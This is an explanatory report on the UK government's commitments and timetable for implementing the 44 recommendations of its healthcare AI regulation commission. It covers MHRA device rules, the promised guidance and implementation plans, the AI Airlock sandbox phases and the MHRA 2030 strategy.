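# The timetable for carrying out the UK's healthcare AI Commission recommendations

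## What did the Commission recommend, and what did the government accept?

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (the Commission) was an independent advisory body that examined how the United Kingdom should regulate artificial intelligence in medicine. It began work in September 2025 and published 44 recommendations a year later. On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 and promised a draft implementation plan by the end of 2026 and a full version by spring 2027. The recommendations cover hospitals, professional practice and what patients learn about their care, and many of them would change the rules on medical devices.

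### How the UK regulates medical software

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK. It is an executive agency of the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), so it has its own chief executive and staff but answers to the department's ministers. It makes sure that devices meet standards of safety, quality and performance, and monitors them for risks that emerge once clinicians and patients are using them.

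Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, whether a product is a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intends it for. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare explained in its engagement report of June 2026 that an AI system probably counts as a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. Other AI systems fall outside the device rules, though data protection or consumer law may still apply to them. The regulations apply in England, Scotland and Wales, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

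The first decision, which regulators call qualification, is whether a product counts as a medical device, and borderline cases cause trouble. Many doctors now use ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation and writes it up. The trade news site HTN reports in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* that recent MHRA guidance excludes a product from the device rules if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review. Other voice products do qualify as devices, so two programs that look alike on a doctor's screen can carry quite different legal obligations.

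The second decision is classification. Great Britain sorts general medical devices into four classes by risk: I, IIa, IIb and III, with III the highest. For most Class I devices, the manufacturer declares that the product meets the requirements and registers it with the MHRA. For the higher classes, an approved body, an independent organisation that the MHRA designates, must examine the evidence before the product goes on sale. The Commission found that many AI-enabled devices are in Class I based only on their manufacturers' declarations. In its view, this leaves a limited understanding of their risks and benefits, and some may need more oversight than self-registration before use.

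Even when an approved body assesses a product, it assesses only the current version. This is reasonable for a hip implant, which will be the same next year, but an AI system can change after assessment if its maker retrains or updates it. Even if the software stays the same, the accuracy its maker measured elsewhere may no longer hold once a hospital installs a new scanner or treats an older population. At a roundtable that the industry body techUK held for the Commission in February 2026, companies pointed out that the same system can carry different risks in different hospitals. Some systems also give different outputs for the same input, so assurance methods that assume predictable behaviour do not work for them.

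The Commission argued that keeping a model safe requires "ongoing upkeep and timely updating", and that the present framework makes this good practice difficult. Freezing the software would therefore not solve the problem. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, told a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026 that medical regulation grew up around products that take many years to bring to market, and that AI develops much faster.

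### A commission without legal powers

The government announced the Commission on 26 September 2025 in a press release, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*. AI was already helping doctors to read brain scans in every stroke unit in England, and half of hospital trusts were deploying it to help diagnose conditions such as lung cancer. Ministers wanted the NHS to become the most AI-enabled health system in the world, and they blamed regulatory uncertainty for holding back other tools, including note-taking assistants. They asked the Commission to advise the MHRA on a new "rulebook", which they promised for 2026. That year, the Commission published only advice on how to write it.

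Alastair Denniston, a consultant ophthalmologist and professor of regulatory science at the University of Birmingham, chaired the Commission. His deputy was Henrietta Hughes, a general practitioner and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. The ten other members included the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, the legal scholar Richard Susskind and Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI in the United States. Four working groups advised them, covering central government departments, the devolved authorities, health systems and technology. According to its *Summary minutes*, the Commission first met on 15 October 2025 and planned to meet monthly until May 2026. Members of the Commission and the working groups received no fee.

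The Commission was "non-statutory", meaning that no Act of Parliament created it. It could not make rules or oblige anyone to follow its advice. The MHRA, which it advised, set it up, ran its secretariat and commissioned its research, and Tallon chaired the working group of government departments. The members could recommend what they liked, but they wrote their advice in constant contact with the officials who would have to act on it.

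### What the evidence showed

The MHRA reported in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), its press release on the final report, that more than 12,000 people contributed evidence. Most of them must have done so by answering a survey, because the survey samples supplied by the Health Foundation, a charity that acted as research partner, add up to 12,241 people. They were 8,000 members of the public, 2,027 NHS staff, and 2,214 adults on a panel run by the polling company Ipsos. The survey of 8,000 is part of an annual series that began in 2023, and its fieldwork ran from July to October 2025, mostly before the Commission existed. This does not make the results any worse, but what the MHRA called "the largest engagement of its kind" was to a considerable extent polling.

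Across the polls, people were most willing to accept AI for administrative tasks and least willing to accept it for deciding which patients to see first. In the Ipsos survey, acceptance fell for every use when the question described AI working without human oversight. Respondents put safety and evidence ahead of speed.

Opinion about the existing regulatory framework was more divided. The Commission's open call for evidence ran from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026 and drew 761 responses, about two thirds of them from individuals. In the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), 77% of patients and members of the public rated the framework as somewhat or too loose, while 65% of industry respondents rated it as somewhat or too restrictive. Healthcare professionals were more likely to rate it as loose (52%) than restrictive (37%), while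 healthcare providers were more likely to rate it as restrictive (48%) than loose (38%). Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how common each view is nationally.

Despite this split, the same respondents agreed much more when they judged the framework area by area. Between 61% and 68% of every group thought the current rules were insufficient on post-market surveillance, the collection and review of evidence about a device after it goes on sale. More than half of the industry respondents also thought the transparency rules were insufficient. A company can, without contradiction, think the checks before sale are too heavy and those after sale too weak. The Commission went on to propose roughly that the regulator shift some of its effort from the former to the latter, which could at least partly satisfy both sides.

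Smaller exercises gave people time to think. In March and April 2026, the Health Foundation and Ipsos held a series of workshops with 78 members of the public (75 according to the June engagement report) in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, but none in Scotland or Northern Ireland. The participants made accuracy their first priority, treated human oversight as a condition of using AI at all, and wanted scrutiny in proportion to risk. The charity National Voices held sessions with 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability, groups that consultations often miss. The MHRA also heard from 117 participants from 31 professional and provider organisations, who were sceptical of accuracy figures from controlled settings and asked for proof of benefit in ordinary clinics.

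Evidence on actual harm is limited. The Health Foundation reviewed how researchers categorise the harms of healthcare AI and found 16 relevant studies among 267 records, with little real-world evidence in any of them. Its review of public attitudes covered 32 studies, most of which asked about hypothetical situations. So the Commission knew a good deal about what people want from regulation and much less about how often AI devices injure patients. That gap is an argument for monitoring devices in use, which would produce the missing figures, but it also means nobody can yet say with much confidence how strict the monitoring should be.

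### The report's three chapters

The Commission's report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), came out on 10 September. The MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) gives its central conclusion as the need for regulation to become "more proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide". The 44 recommendations fall under three chapter headings that reflect this, moving from the product to the health system around it and then to the public.

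"Proportionate lifecycle regulation" concerns the device and its maker. Lifecycle regulation means assessing a device before sale and throughout its working life. The Commission wants a clearer legal definition of a medical device, and a classification system that deals with self-declared Class I products without burdening the harmless ones. It also wants the MHRA to be able to authorise future changes to a device in advance, so that a maker can update a model and still comply with the rules. New models could enter use early under close supervision and be allowed wider use as evidence came in. The MHRA's press release compares this route to a learner driver's L-plates.

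In return, manufacturers would report more regularly on how their devices perform once on the market, and would follow a set process for telling the regulator when performance declines. Those who broke the law could face fines. The Commission also recommended improving the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and professionals report suspected problems to the MHRA. The call for evidence had found that some healthcare professionals did not know the scheme covers devices. The MHRA would also make more use of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out real products under supervision so that the regulator can see where its rules fail. The MHRA has run one for AI, the AI Airlock, since 2024.

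The second chapter, "System-wide responsibility and safe management", notes that a device's performance depends partly on the people using it, so rules for manufacturers are not enough. The Commission proposes a "shared-responsibility model" in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties, and the contract between a manufacturer and a hospital records who controls which risk. The proposal reflects a fear, raised by participants at the techUK roundtable, that clinicians would become "liability sinks", answerable for the errors of systems they had neither designed nor chosen. The Commission also proposes that health departments draw up tools to help hospitals judge whether they are ready to use a given product.

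Under the third chapter, "Trust, transparency and predictability", patients would learn, within reason, when AI plays a part in their care, and anyone could look up a device's safety record, including adverse incidents. The MHRA already publishes something comparable for medicines. Predictability is mainly for companies, which would get reliable ways to talk to regulators early in a product's development.

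The three groups of recommendations differ in who has to act, which matters more for a timetable than the number in each. Much of the first group falls to the MHRA, with help from Parliament where the law has to change. The second depends largely on the DHSC, its counterparts in the devolved governments, and hospitals, over which the MHRA has no general authority. The third needs action from both the MHRA and these other bodies. Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive and a member of the Commission, said on publication that the "real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to put AI into use and monitor it safely.

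### What acceptance commits the government to

The government answered in 26 days. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), a 42-page policy paper, accepts every recommendation, names the first priorities for delivery and gives initial next steps for each. The quick reply is not very surprising. Tallon had said at the launch, a year before the recommendations were written, that his agency "will act on the recommendations of the Commission". The departments that had to reply had also sat on a working group throughout, so they had plenty of time to object to anything they could not accept.

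Accepting a recommendation is a statement of policy in which ministers tell Parliament and the public that they agree with the advice and intend to follow it. Others can then hold them to that commitment. Acceptance does not change the law, so the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 and manufacturers' obligations were the same on 7 October as on 5 October. It also does not set money aside, and a later government may change the policy. Because the Commission had no statutory footing, the government has no legal duty to carry out its advice. A minister who lets an accepted recommendation lapse can expect awkward questions in Parliament and some bad press, but probably few other consequences.

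What the government commits to by accepting a recommendation also depends on how the recommendation is worded. On redress for patients whose care falls below a reasonable standard, the Commission asked the DHSC to "convene relevant healthcare organisations" to work on the matter together. Accepting this commits the government to holding the meetings, and whether patients get better redress depends on their outcome. *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report* (Bone, 2026) quotes the government as committing the UK "to developing a world-leading agile approach to AI device regulation", which sets no end date. The MHRA's explainers of the same day, for patients, staff, hospitals and companies, are also tentative, describing what the recommendations "could" mean in practice.

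A recent precedent is the government's response to another advisory body, the Regulatory Horizons Council. In March 2025 it accepted all 15 of the Council's recommendations on AI as a medical device, according to HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025), but its commitments were more modest than full acceptance suggests. On bias, and on whether a product works as well for new groups of patients as for those it was tested on, the response, *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, said that the general requirements of the 2002 Regulations already covered the risk, and promised guidance. The Council had also asked for a long-term funding commitment so that the MHRA could do the work. HTN reported that the government accepted this "in principle", said it continued to support appropriate funding for the agency, and pointed to £1 million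 it had provided. Six months later the MHRA launched the Commission to review the rules for AI again.

The number of recommendations accepted is therefore weak evidence that any particular change will happen. A date, a responsible body and a budget for each recommendation would be better evidence. The government has promised dates and responsible bodies in its implementation plan.

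## What has the government promised to publish, and by when?

The implementation plan is one of several things that the government promised on 6 October 2026. Most of the dates come from the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the press release that accompanied the government response. In date order, with the undated ones last, the commitments are:

| What is due | Who owes it | Date | Wording |
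|---|---|---|---|
| Webinar for companies applying to AI Airlock Phase 3 | MHRA | 22 October 2026 | "taking place" |
| Choice of the first companies for AI Airlock Phase 3 | MHRA | November 2026 | "will be selected" |
| Draft guidance on changes to AI-enabled medical devices | MHRA | By December 2026 | "committed to issue" |
| Draft implementation plan | The government | End of 2026 | Not among the dated commitments in the MHRA's press release |
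| Consultation on qualification and classification | MHRA | 2027 | "will also begin next year by consulting" |
| Full implementation plan for all 44 recommendations | The government | By spring 2027 | "will be published" |
| Progress updates | The government | After the full plan, at no stated interval | "regular progress updates to follow" |
| Staged authorisation pathways | The government | None | "exploring" |
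| Better patient engagement, access to redress and fair sharing of benefits | The government, with health bodies | None | "committed to working with partners" |

### How firm the wording is

The firmest of these promises is the draft guidance, which the MHRA is "committed to issue" "by December 2026". That could mean before the month begins or before it ends, though the second reading is more natural. Robinson (2026), in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, called December a "target" and spring 2027 a "deadline" for the full plan, but the MHRA used "by" for both dates.

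The timing of the promised consultation is less clear. "Will also begin next year by consulting" may mean that the consultation will be the MHRA's first act of 2027, or only that the work will start with a consultation at some point that year. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) repeated the phrase three weeks later without clarifying it. Whether the consultation comes in January or November matters to a company whose self-declared Class I product might move to a higher class. The commitment is only to consult, so the MHRA could keep it by consulting on time even if it then took two years to consider the responses.

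The promise to "explore" commits the government to the least. A few meetings and an internal paper would fulfil it, and it has no deadline.

The promises to patients are also weak, and at least one well-informed reader has taken them to be stronger than they are. Robinson reported that Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, wrote on LinkedIn that she welcomed the commitment to "ensure there are clear routes to redress when things go wrong". The MHRA had written only that the government would work with partners to "improve access to redress". Making a complaints process slightly easier to find would meet that wording, even though an injured patient might still find the process unclear.

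### Two drafts in the same weeks

The draft guidance and the draft implementation plan are both due around December 2026, so a headline about a "draft" from the MHRA could refer to either. They are separate commitments, and publishing the guidance would not fulfil the promise to publish the plan. The guidance is for manufacturers and covers how to manage changes to a device already on the market, so a company could use it to prepare its next software update. The plan is a timetable for public bodies covering all 44 recommendations. It would show the company when other rules might change, but not how to handle its update.

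The end-of-2026 date for the draft plan is much less well supported than the other dates. The MHRA did not include a draft plan among the dated commitments in its press release, and Robinson's list of key dates has only the December guidance and the spring 2027 roadmap. Anyone who wants to hold ministers to the end of 2026 should first check that the government response gives that date, and exactly how it is worded.

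A draft would still be useful because it would show hospitals, companies and the devolved governments their deadlines before they become official, so they could object to any they can't meet. If it came out on 31 December, they would have two months to do this before the start of March, or five before the end of May.

### What the full plan has to contain

The MHRA promised that the full plan, or roadmap, would set out "timelines and responsibilities across all 44 recommendations". This is a little weaker than promising a timeline and a responsible body for each one. The MHRA could keep its promise with a plan that grouped ten recommendations under one end date and named "the MHRA and partners" as their owner. To be of much use, the plan needs to list each recommendation separately, with a delivery target, a deadline and a responsible body.

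The delivery target is what will exist when the work is finished. For some recommendations it is obvious. If the MHRA is to have the power to fine companies, the target is a law that allows it to. Other recommendations have no clear end point. The Commission wanted a better Yellow Card scheme, but almost any change to the website could count as an improvement. Since some healthcare professionals did not know that the scheme covers devices, a sensible target might be the share of professionals who know this. The recommendation on redress most needs a target, because the DHSC could hold the recommended meeting in an afternoon.

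A date for each step would make delays easier to notice early. Reforming classification, for example, means opening a consultation, responding to it and then probably changing the law. If the plan gave only the final date, several years away, the work could fall a year behind before anyone outside government knew.

The plan can easily name a responsible body for recommendations that the MHRA can carry out alone. This is harder for the recommendations on shared responsibility, which need the DHSC, the devolved governments, hospitals and regulators to act together. If the plan lists all four without naming a lead, each can wait for the others to act. The Health Research Authority, which protects the interests of patients in health research, welcomed the response the day it was published. In the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026),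 its chief executive, Matt Westmore, promised to keep working with the MHRA so that research rules stay clear and connected as AI develops. The plan would have to turn promises like this into tasks with dates.

The order of events makes this harder. The full plan is due by spring 2027, but the consultation on classification will happen at some point in 2027, so the plan may well have to schedule a reform before the government knows what the reform is. The monitoring of devices already in use presents the same problem, because the MHRA wants to learn from AI Airlock Phase 3 before it writes new guidance, and it was due to choose the first companies only in November 2026. For recommendations like these, the government can honestly give a date only for the next decision, which seems acceptable as long as the plan includes that date.

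The government has not promised to publish budgets. The MHRA mentioned money for one item, the AI Airlock, which has three more years of government funding. Any other recommendation could have a published owner and deadline but lack the staff to carry it out.

### Priorities, first steps and oversight

The government response already includes some of what the plan is meant to cover. According to the MHRA, it sets "initial delivery priorities" and a next step for each recommendation. There are ten priority areas, though the MHRA first gave the number as nine in its press release and corrected it the same day. A priority area is not the same as a recommendation, so having ten areas does not mean that 34 recommendations have to wait.

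The first steps in the press release mostly concern product regulation, where the MHRA can do the most on its own. It will write the guidance on changes and run the consultation on classification. Staged authorisation has no date, although Healthcare Today also placed it among the priority areas.

The MHRA began one step immediately, opening applications on 6 October for the third phase of the AI Airlock. In this phase, companies, regulators and healthcare organisations will test ways of monitoring real devices after hospitals start to use them. Alastair Denniston, who chaired the Commission, told Healthcare Today that this put the lifecycle approach "into action from day one". The approach will affect only the companies that take part until the MHRA turns what it learns into guidance or ministers change the law.

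Much less is public about who will check that the work gets done. Robinson quoted Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, as saying that the government was "setting out a clear plan and oversight structure". Tallon did not say who would be part of this structure, who would chair it or how often it would meet. The choice of chair matters because the MHRA is responsible for so many of the actions. Tallon chaired the working group of government departments that advised the Commission, and a similar group could probably start quickly because its members already know one another. But if he chaired the oversight group too, he would be judging his own agency's progress, and a chair from outside the MHRA would find it easier to say that the agency was late.

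People outside government will have to rely on the progress updates. The MHRA called them "regular", which could mean every month or every year, and did not say whether they would list missed deadlines. In the same press release, James Frith, the health innovation minister, described the reforms as a "continually-evolving process". He was talking about the technology, and the point is fair, but it also gives the government a reason to revise its dates. The updates would be more useful if they printed the old date beside any new one, so that readers could see what had slipped without finding the original plan.

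### One recommendation followed through: staged authorisation

The Commission recommended letting new AI models into use early under close supervision, a route the MHRA compared to L-plates. The government has kept the idea but has promised only to explore "new staged authorisation pathways", not to create one. The MHRA describes the early use as taking place in the NHS, so it is unclear whether private clinics could take part.

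Suppose a company's software looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays. It did well on stored images, but few clinics have tried it on new patients. Under staged authorisation, three hospitals might use it first, with a radiologist checking every result. Somebody would first have to decide how good the results on stored images must be. Somebody would also have to make sure the radiologists do check, and the MHRA has no general authority over hospitals. The company would need to know what it must show to expand from three hospitals to thirty, perhaps that the rate of missed cancers stays below a set maximum over a set number of patients. There would also have to be a rule for withdrawing the software if it did badly.

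In spring 2027, the plan only needs to set out who will answer these questions and when. An entry such as "MHRA to explore options, 2027 to 2028" would keep the government's promise but be too vague for the company to plan around. A better entry would give one month by which the MHRA and the DHSC will publish the proposed stages, the evidence each requires and the hospitals' duties, and another by which ministers will decide whether the route needs new law. The company could then at least judge whether to wait for the new route or use the existing one.

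### What "spring" means, and what follows a missed date

The implementation plan is due "by" spring 2027, which could reasonably mean any date from the end of February to 21 June, a spread of almost four months. British governments often date their promises by season, and there does not seem to be a binding rule about which months count. Meteorologists count spring from 1 March to 31 May, while the astronomical spring of 2027 runs from 20 March to 21 June. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* response, ministers promised a strategy on computing power "in Spring 2025", but "by" is less clear. Strictly, it could mean before spring starts, though ministers would probably consider themselves on time until it ends.

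In its minutes for March 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare noted that its task was to publish recommendations "by summer 2026". It published them on 10 September, ten days after the end of summer by the meteorological calendar but still within summer by the astronomical one. A company that had planned a product launch around a report in June would have lost three months.

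The commitments are only policy, so the government faces no automatic consequence if it misses a date. Pressure has to come from Parliament, where a select committee (a group of MPs that examines a department's work) can call officials to give evidence.

The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, has applied such pressure through recommendations about the government's own use of AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported its progress to the committee in correspondence of 21 May 2026, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers. The department had delayed a framework for buying AI from January to September 2026, and work on digital leadership from June to December. It finished a third task, on the shortage of digital skills, on 11 May, after a March deadline.

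The committee got the old and new dates in writing, along with an account of the work under way, so anyone can see that the buying framework slipped by eight months. It could not make the department go faster, but the department was answering to MPs who had made the recommendations and could ask about them again. The Commission, by contrast, was temporary, and the government will provide the progress updates on the Commission's recommendations.

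## What has been published or started since October 2026?

As of 6 December 2026, neither the draft implementation plan nor the draft guidance on changes to AI-enabled medical devices appears to have been published. The plan is due by 31 December, and so is the guidance if its "by December" deadline includes the month itself. The MHRA has opened a new phase of the AI Airlock, launched a second sandbox for mental health products and published a strategy that runs to 2030.

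| Item | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government response and four explainers | Out since 6 October |
| AI Airlock Phase 3 | Open for applications since 6 October; the webinar took place on 22 October |
| First Phase 3 participants | Due in November; no names public |
| Draft guidance on changes to devices | Due by December; no sign of it |
| Draft implementation plan | Due by the end of 2026; no sign of it |
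| Consultation on qualification and classification | Not due until 2027 |
| Full implementation plan | Not due until spring 2027 |
| Progress updates | Not due until after the full plan |
| Staged authorisation pathways | No date; no sign of a proposal |
| Patient engagement, redress and fair sharing of benefits | No date; no sign of a proposal |

The choice of Phase 3 participants is the only step that may already be late. On 6 December the MHRA was still inviting applications on its *AI Airlock* web page and had named no participants there. It says it will list them once they are "onboarded", so it may have chosen them in November and still be settling terms. It may also have missed its end-of-November date, which was ambitious. For Phase 2, the MHRA held a webinar on 19 June 2025, and the chosen participants met for their first event in October. For Phase 3, it allowed at most 39 days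 between the webinar and the end of November.

### What carries out a recommendation

The four explainers published on 6 October describe what the recommendations could mean, but don't carry any of them out. GOV.UK labels the MHRA's page of explainers "Guidance", as it does documents that tell manufacturers how to comply with the law. Someone searching the site for new MHRA guidance on AI could therefore mistake the explainers for the draft due in December.

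AI Airlock Phase 3 can more plausibly be counted as carrying out a recommendation, because the Commission asked the MHRA to make more use of sandboxes and the MHRA is now doing so. But the DHSC had funded the programme, and the MHRA had announced Phase 3, before the Commission reported in September. According to Health Tech World's *MHRA expands AI Airlock programme with a £3.6 million funding boost* (2026), the DHSC had by April allocated £1.2 million a year to the programme for 2026 to 2029. On 8 April, the MHRA (2026) announced that it would release the design of Phase 3 and call for applications later in the year.

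Phase 3 would almost certainly have gone ahead even if ministers had rejected all 44 recommendations. The MHRA says the Commission informed the testing themes, which is plausible, although Phase 2 had already covered post-market surveillance. Phase 3's launch on the day ministers accepted the recommendations is therefore poor evidence of how quickly the government can start work that isn't already planned and funded.

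### AI Airlock Phase 3

Each participant in the Airlock, a regulatory sandbox, brings a real product that raises a problem the existing rules handle badly. MHRA staff examine it with the developer, the NHS and other regulators, partly through tests and partly through "simulation workshops" (roundtables on a particular regulatory question). The MHRA then publishes what they learned. When it chose the pilot products, the MHRA pointed out that a place in the Airlock is not regulatory approval. A participant's device still has to meet the ordinary requirements before sale.

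Phase 3 deals with post-market surveillance and the wider oversight of a device throughout its life. For example, if a hospital uses software to detect disease in photographs of the retina and then buys a new camera, the software may start to miss cases. The manufacturer might not notice because the images stay in the hospital, and the hospital might not notice because it doesn't know what error rate to expect. The correct diagnosis for a missed patient may emerge only months later, when the patient's sight gets worse.

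One way around the delay is to watch for indirect signs, such as a sudden drop in the share of patients the software refers to a specialist, though that could also happen because the clinic has begun to see healthier patients. The Commission asked for a set process for reporting declining performance, which would need to specify how large a drop justifies an investigation, who pays for it, and when the manufacturer must tell the MHRA. Trials with real devices are a sensible way to look for answers.

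Phase 3 is open to more than device manufacturers. In its press release of 6 October, the MHRA invited "eligible developers of AI-enabled medical devices", but on the programme's page it also welcomes academics and developers of "related, innovative solutions" who want to propose answers to the problems it has set. The wider invitation makes sense because a company that sells monitoring software to hospitals may not have a medical device of its own.

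The MHRA's programme page gives no end date for Phase 3, but Phase 2 took about eight months. Its participants met in October 2025 and tested their products until March 2026, and the MHRA had published its findings by 9 June. If the Phase 3 participants began in January 2027 and worked at the same speed, their findings would come out in about September 2027. The date will probably be later, because the MHRA says the longer funding will allow "more ambitious, longer-term testing". Either way, the government will have to write the full implementation plan, due by spring 2027, without the Phase 3 findings.

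The MHRA says that Phase 3 will "directly inform future MHRA guidance and policy", but that its reports on the earlier phases are not formal guidance. A manufacturer can learn from such a report what the regulator is thinking, but cannot rely on it to show what will satisfy the law.

Phase 2 is one example of how long it takes to turn such work into guidance. On 11 February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop on post-market surveillance and predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer agrees in advance which changes it may make to a device and how it will test each one. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* includes the participants' suggestions to the agency. Draft guidance on managing changes is due by December, ten months after the workshop, and the MHRA will then have to produce a final version. At that pace, guidance based on Phase 3 would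 reach manufacturers in 2028 at the earliest.

### What the earlier phases tested and found

The MHRA launched the Airlock in spring 2024 and has completed two phases, which together involved 11 participants and seven regulatory challenges. The pilot ran until April 2025. To enter it, a company had to show that its device could benefit patients and the NHS, was new in some way, and raised a regulatory problem ready for testing. The MHRA announced five technologies for the pilot but now counts four products.

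The companies in the pilot included Philips, Newton's Tree, OncoFlow and Automedica, according to Government Transformation's *MHRA selects seven healthcare tools for next phase of ‘AI Airlock’ testing*. Health Tech World's *MHRA opens second round of AI testing scheme* describes two of the projects. Automedica examined retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model bases its answers on passages it looks up in a verified source. Newton's Tree tested a service that monitors AI products in clinics for safety problems and for drift, a gradual change in performance. This was an early attempt at the problem Phase 3 now addresses.

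Government Transformation lists several improvements that the pilot helped to identify. Regulators need better methods for validating synthetic data, the artificial records developers use when they have too few real ones. Developers need to explain more clearly how a system reaches its decisions. Both have to deal with "hallucinations", made-up statements that a language model presents as fact. All of these concern what a company should show about its product, and most of the work can happen before sale.

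Digital Health's *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox* reported that the pilot also showed a need to keep monitoring products on the market for changes in performance and for over-reliance by users. If clinicians gradually stop checking the software's output, more of its errors will reach patients, even if it is as accurate as when it was assessed. This is hard for a manufacturer to detect because only the hospital can see whether clinicians still check, so a monitoring scheme that collects data from manufacturers alone would miss the problem.

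For Phase 2 the MHRA chose seven candidates from 51 applications. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) names them as Tortus, Numan, Panakeia, Octopath, Deep X AI, Eye2Gene and NHS England's Federated Data Platform. Their products covered clinical note-taking, cancer diagnostics, the detection of rare eye diseases and support for people in obesity treatment, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). The candidates worked on three problems that, in the words of the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, the pilot had identified as "critical and unresolved":

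- **Intended purpose.** AI systems can gain new functions after sale. A note-taking program that began to suggest diagnoses, for example, could become a device through an ordinary software update. Phase 2 looked at how to define the purpose of such products and hold manufacturers to it, and at how to validate devices that use generative AI.
- **Changes and monitoring.** The MHRA wanted to know how manufacturers could update AI systems safely without a full reassessment each time, using change control plans and post-market surveillance together.
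- **Diagnostic tests.** Some AI products interpret samples such as blood or tissue. Phase 2 examined how a company should measure the performance of these products.

The implementation plan has to schedule work on each of these problems. Intended purpose falls under the 2027 consultation on qualification and classification, and changes fall under the December guidance. The MHRA already has some experience of both with real products, which should help it draft faster than it could from theory.

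However, there were only eleven participants, and all of them volunteered. One product that fits no category is enough to prove that the categories have a gap, but so few cases can't show how many devices on the market have the same problem, or how much it would cost an ordinary manufacturer to fix. The participants also had regular access to MHRA staff, unlike a company that follows published guidance on its own. The MHRA would need to try an Airlock method on companies without that help before relying on it for every manufacturer.

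### A second sandbox, for mental health

On 23 November 2026 the MHRA launched a separate sandbox for mental health products jointly with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments and technologies are worth using in the NHS. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) describes the sandbox as an expansion of the Airlock that will build on the Commission's recommendations. Developers can already apply. The two bodies are interested in products ranging from therapeutic chatbots to virtual-reality therapy that uses AI.

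Like Phase 3, this sandbox grew out of work that predates the Commission. It is part of the second phase of a digital mental health technology programme that began in 2023 with funding from Wellcome, a charitable foundation. The MHRA has linked the sandbox to the recommendations, but its launch is not evidence that accepting them brought new money or staff.

The sandbox may still help with the work on qualification. The MHRA cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, and notes that some of these chatbots may have a medical purpose and others may not. Suppose one company offers its chatbot as a treatment for depression and another offers a similar one as a friendly companion. The first is probably a medical device and the second probably isn't, though a depressed person might use either in the same way. The MHRA will have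 to deal with such pairs in its 2027 consultation, and it would have concrete cases to consult on if the sandbox had already examined a few.

NICE will use its Health Technology Innovation Assessment Lab, where it can test new methods without affecting its current evaluations. Developers who want the NHS to buy a product often need to satisfy both NICE and the MHRA, so joint work could save them from collecting two sets of evidence. The sandbox announcement gives no date for results.

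### The MHRA 2030 Strategy

The MHRA published its strategy to 2030 on 14 October 2026, eight days after the government accepted the recommendations. The strategy covers medicines as well as devices. *MHRA announces strategy to streamline regulation in the AI era*, a report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, describes the agency's commitments and steps through 2030.

*UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026), a reposted government release, sets out the MHRA's plans for devices. They include a "modern, adaptive framework for AI as a medical device", a new Centre for AI and Digital Health, and better data on devices, including the ability to trace them. The MHRA also plans to make more use of decisions by trusted foreign regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By 2030 it wants to offer a global standard for safe and agile regulation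 of medical technology and AI.

The 2030 date matters to the timetable mainly as an outer limit. If the MHRA wants the new framework in place by then, it has a little over three years from the full implementation plan to finish the relevant changes. But an ambition for the whole agency is much weaker than a deadline for a single recommendation, and the MHRA could claim to have met it with several of the 44 recommendations unfinished.

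The plan needs a single team responsible for the MHRA's share of the work, and the planned centre might be that team. The release does not give an opening date or describe the centre's staff. Until the MHRA settles both, the plan can hardly make the centre responsible for anything due in 2027.

A regulator can use foreign decisions through reliance, where it considers another regulator's assessment but makes its own decision, or through recognition, where it accepts the other's approval as enough. Either could bring AI devices to British patients sooner and free MHRA staff for other work. But if the MHRA recognised an American approval, it would have to decide whether the manufacturer could also make the later changes the FDA had agreed to, or would need a separate plan for Britain. That decision affects the rules on changes and on monitoring, so it would make sense for the implementation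 plan to schedule them together.

The government has already set a date for some of this. The *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) economic growth goals* require the agency to carry out a major package of medical technology reforms by April 2027, including indefinite recognition, which presumably means accepting some foreign approvals without an expiry date. The full implementation plan is due that spring, so the MHRA may have to finish both at about the same time. The goals also set a September 2026 deadline for the strategy, which the MHRA missed by two weeks.

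### Boston, London and Manchester

Jessica Paulsen, the MHRA's deputy director for AI and software, was due to speak on 20 October at the MedTech Conference in Boston, run by the American trade association AdvaMed. In quotations released the day before, she said that the UK was "moving from policy into practice" and gave the Airlock as an example. She also called close collaboration with the FDA and other regulators "critical", because companies sell the same technologies worldwide.

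British and American regulators discussed work in progress on frameworks better suited to generative AI at the conference that day, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Paulsen's released remarks included no dates beyond those the government had given two weeks earlier.

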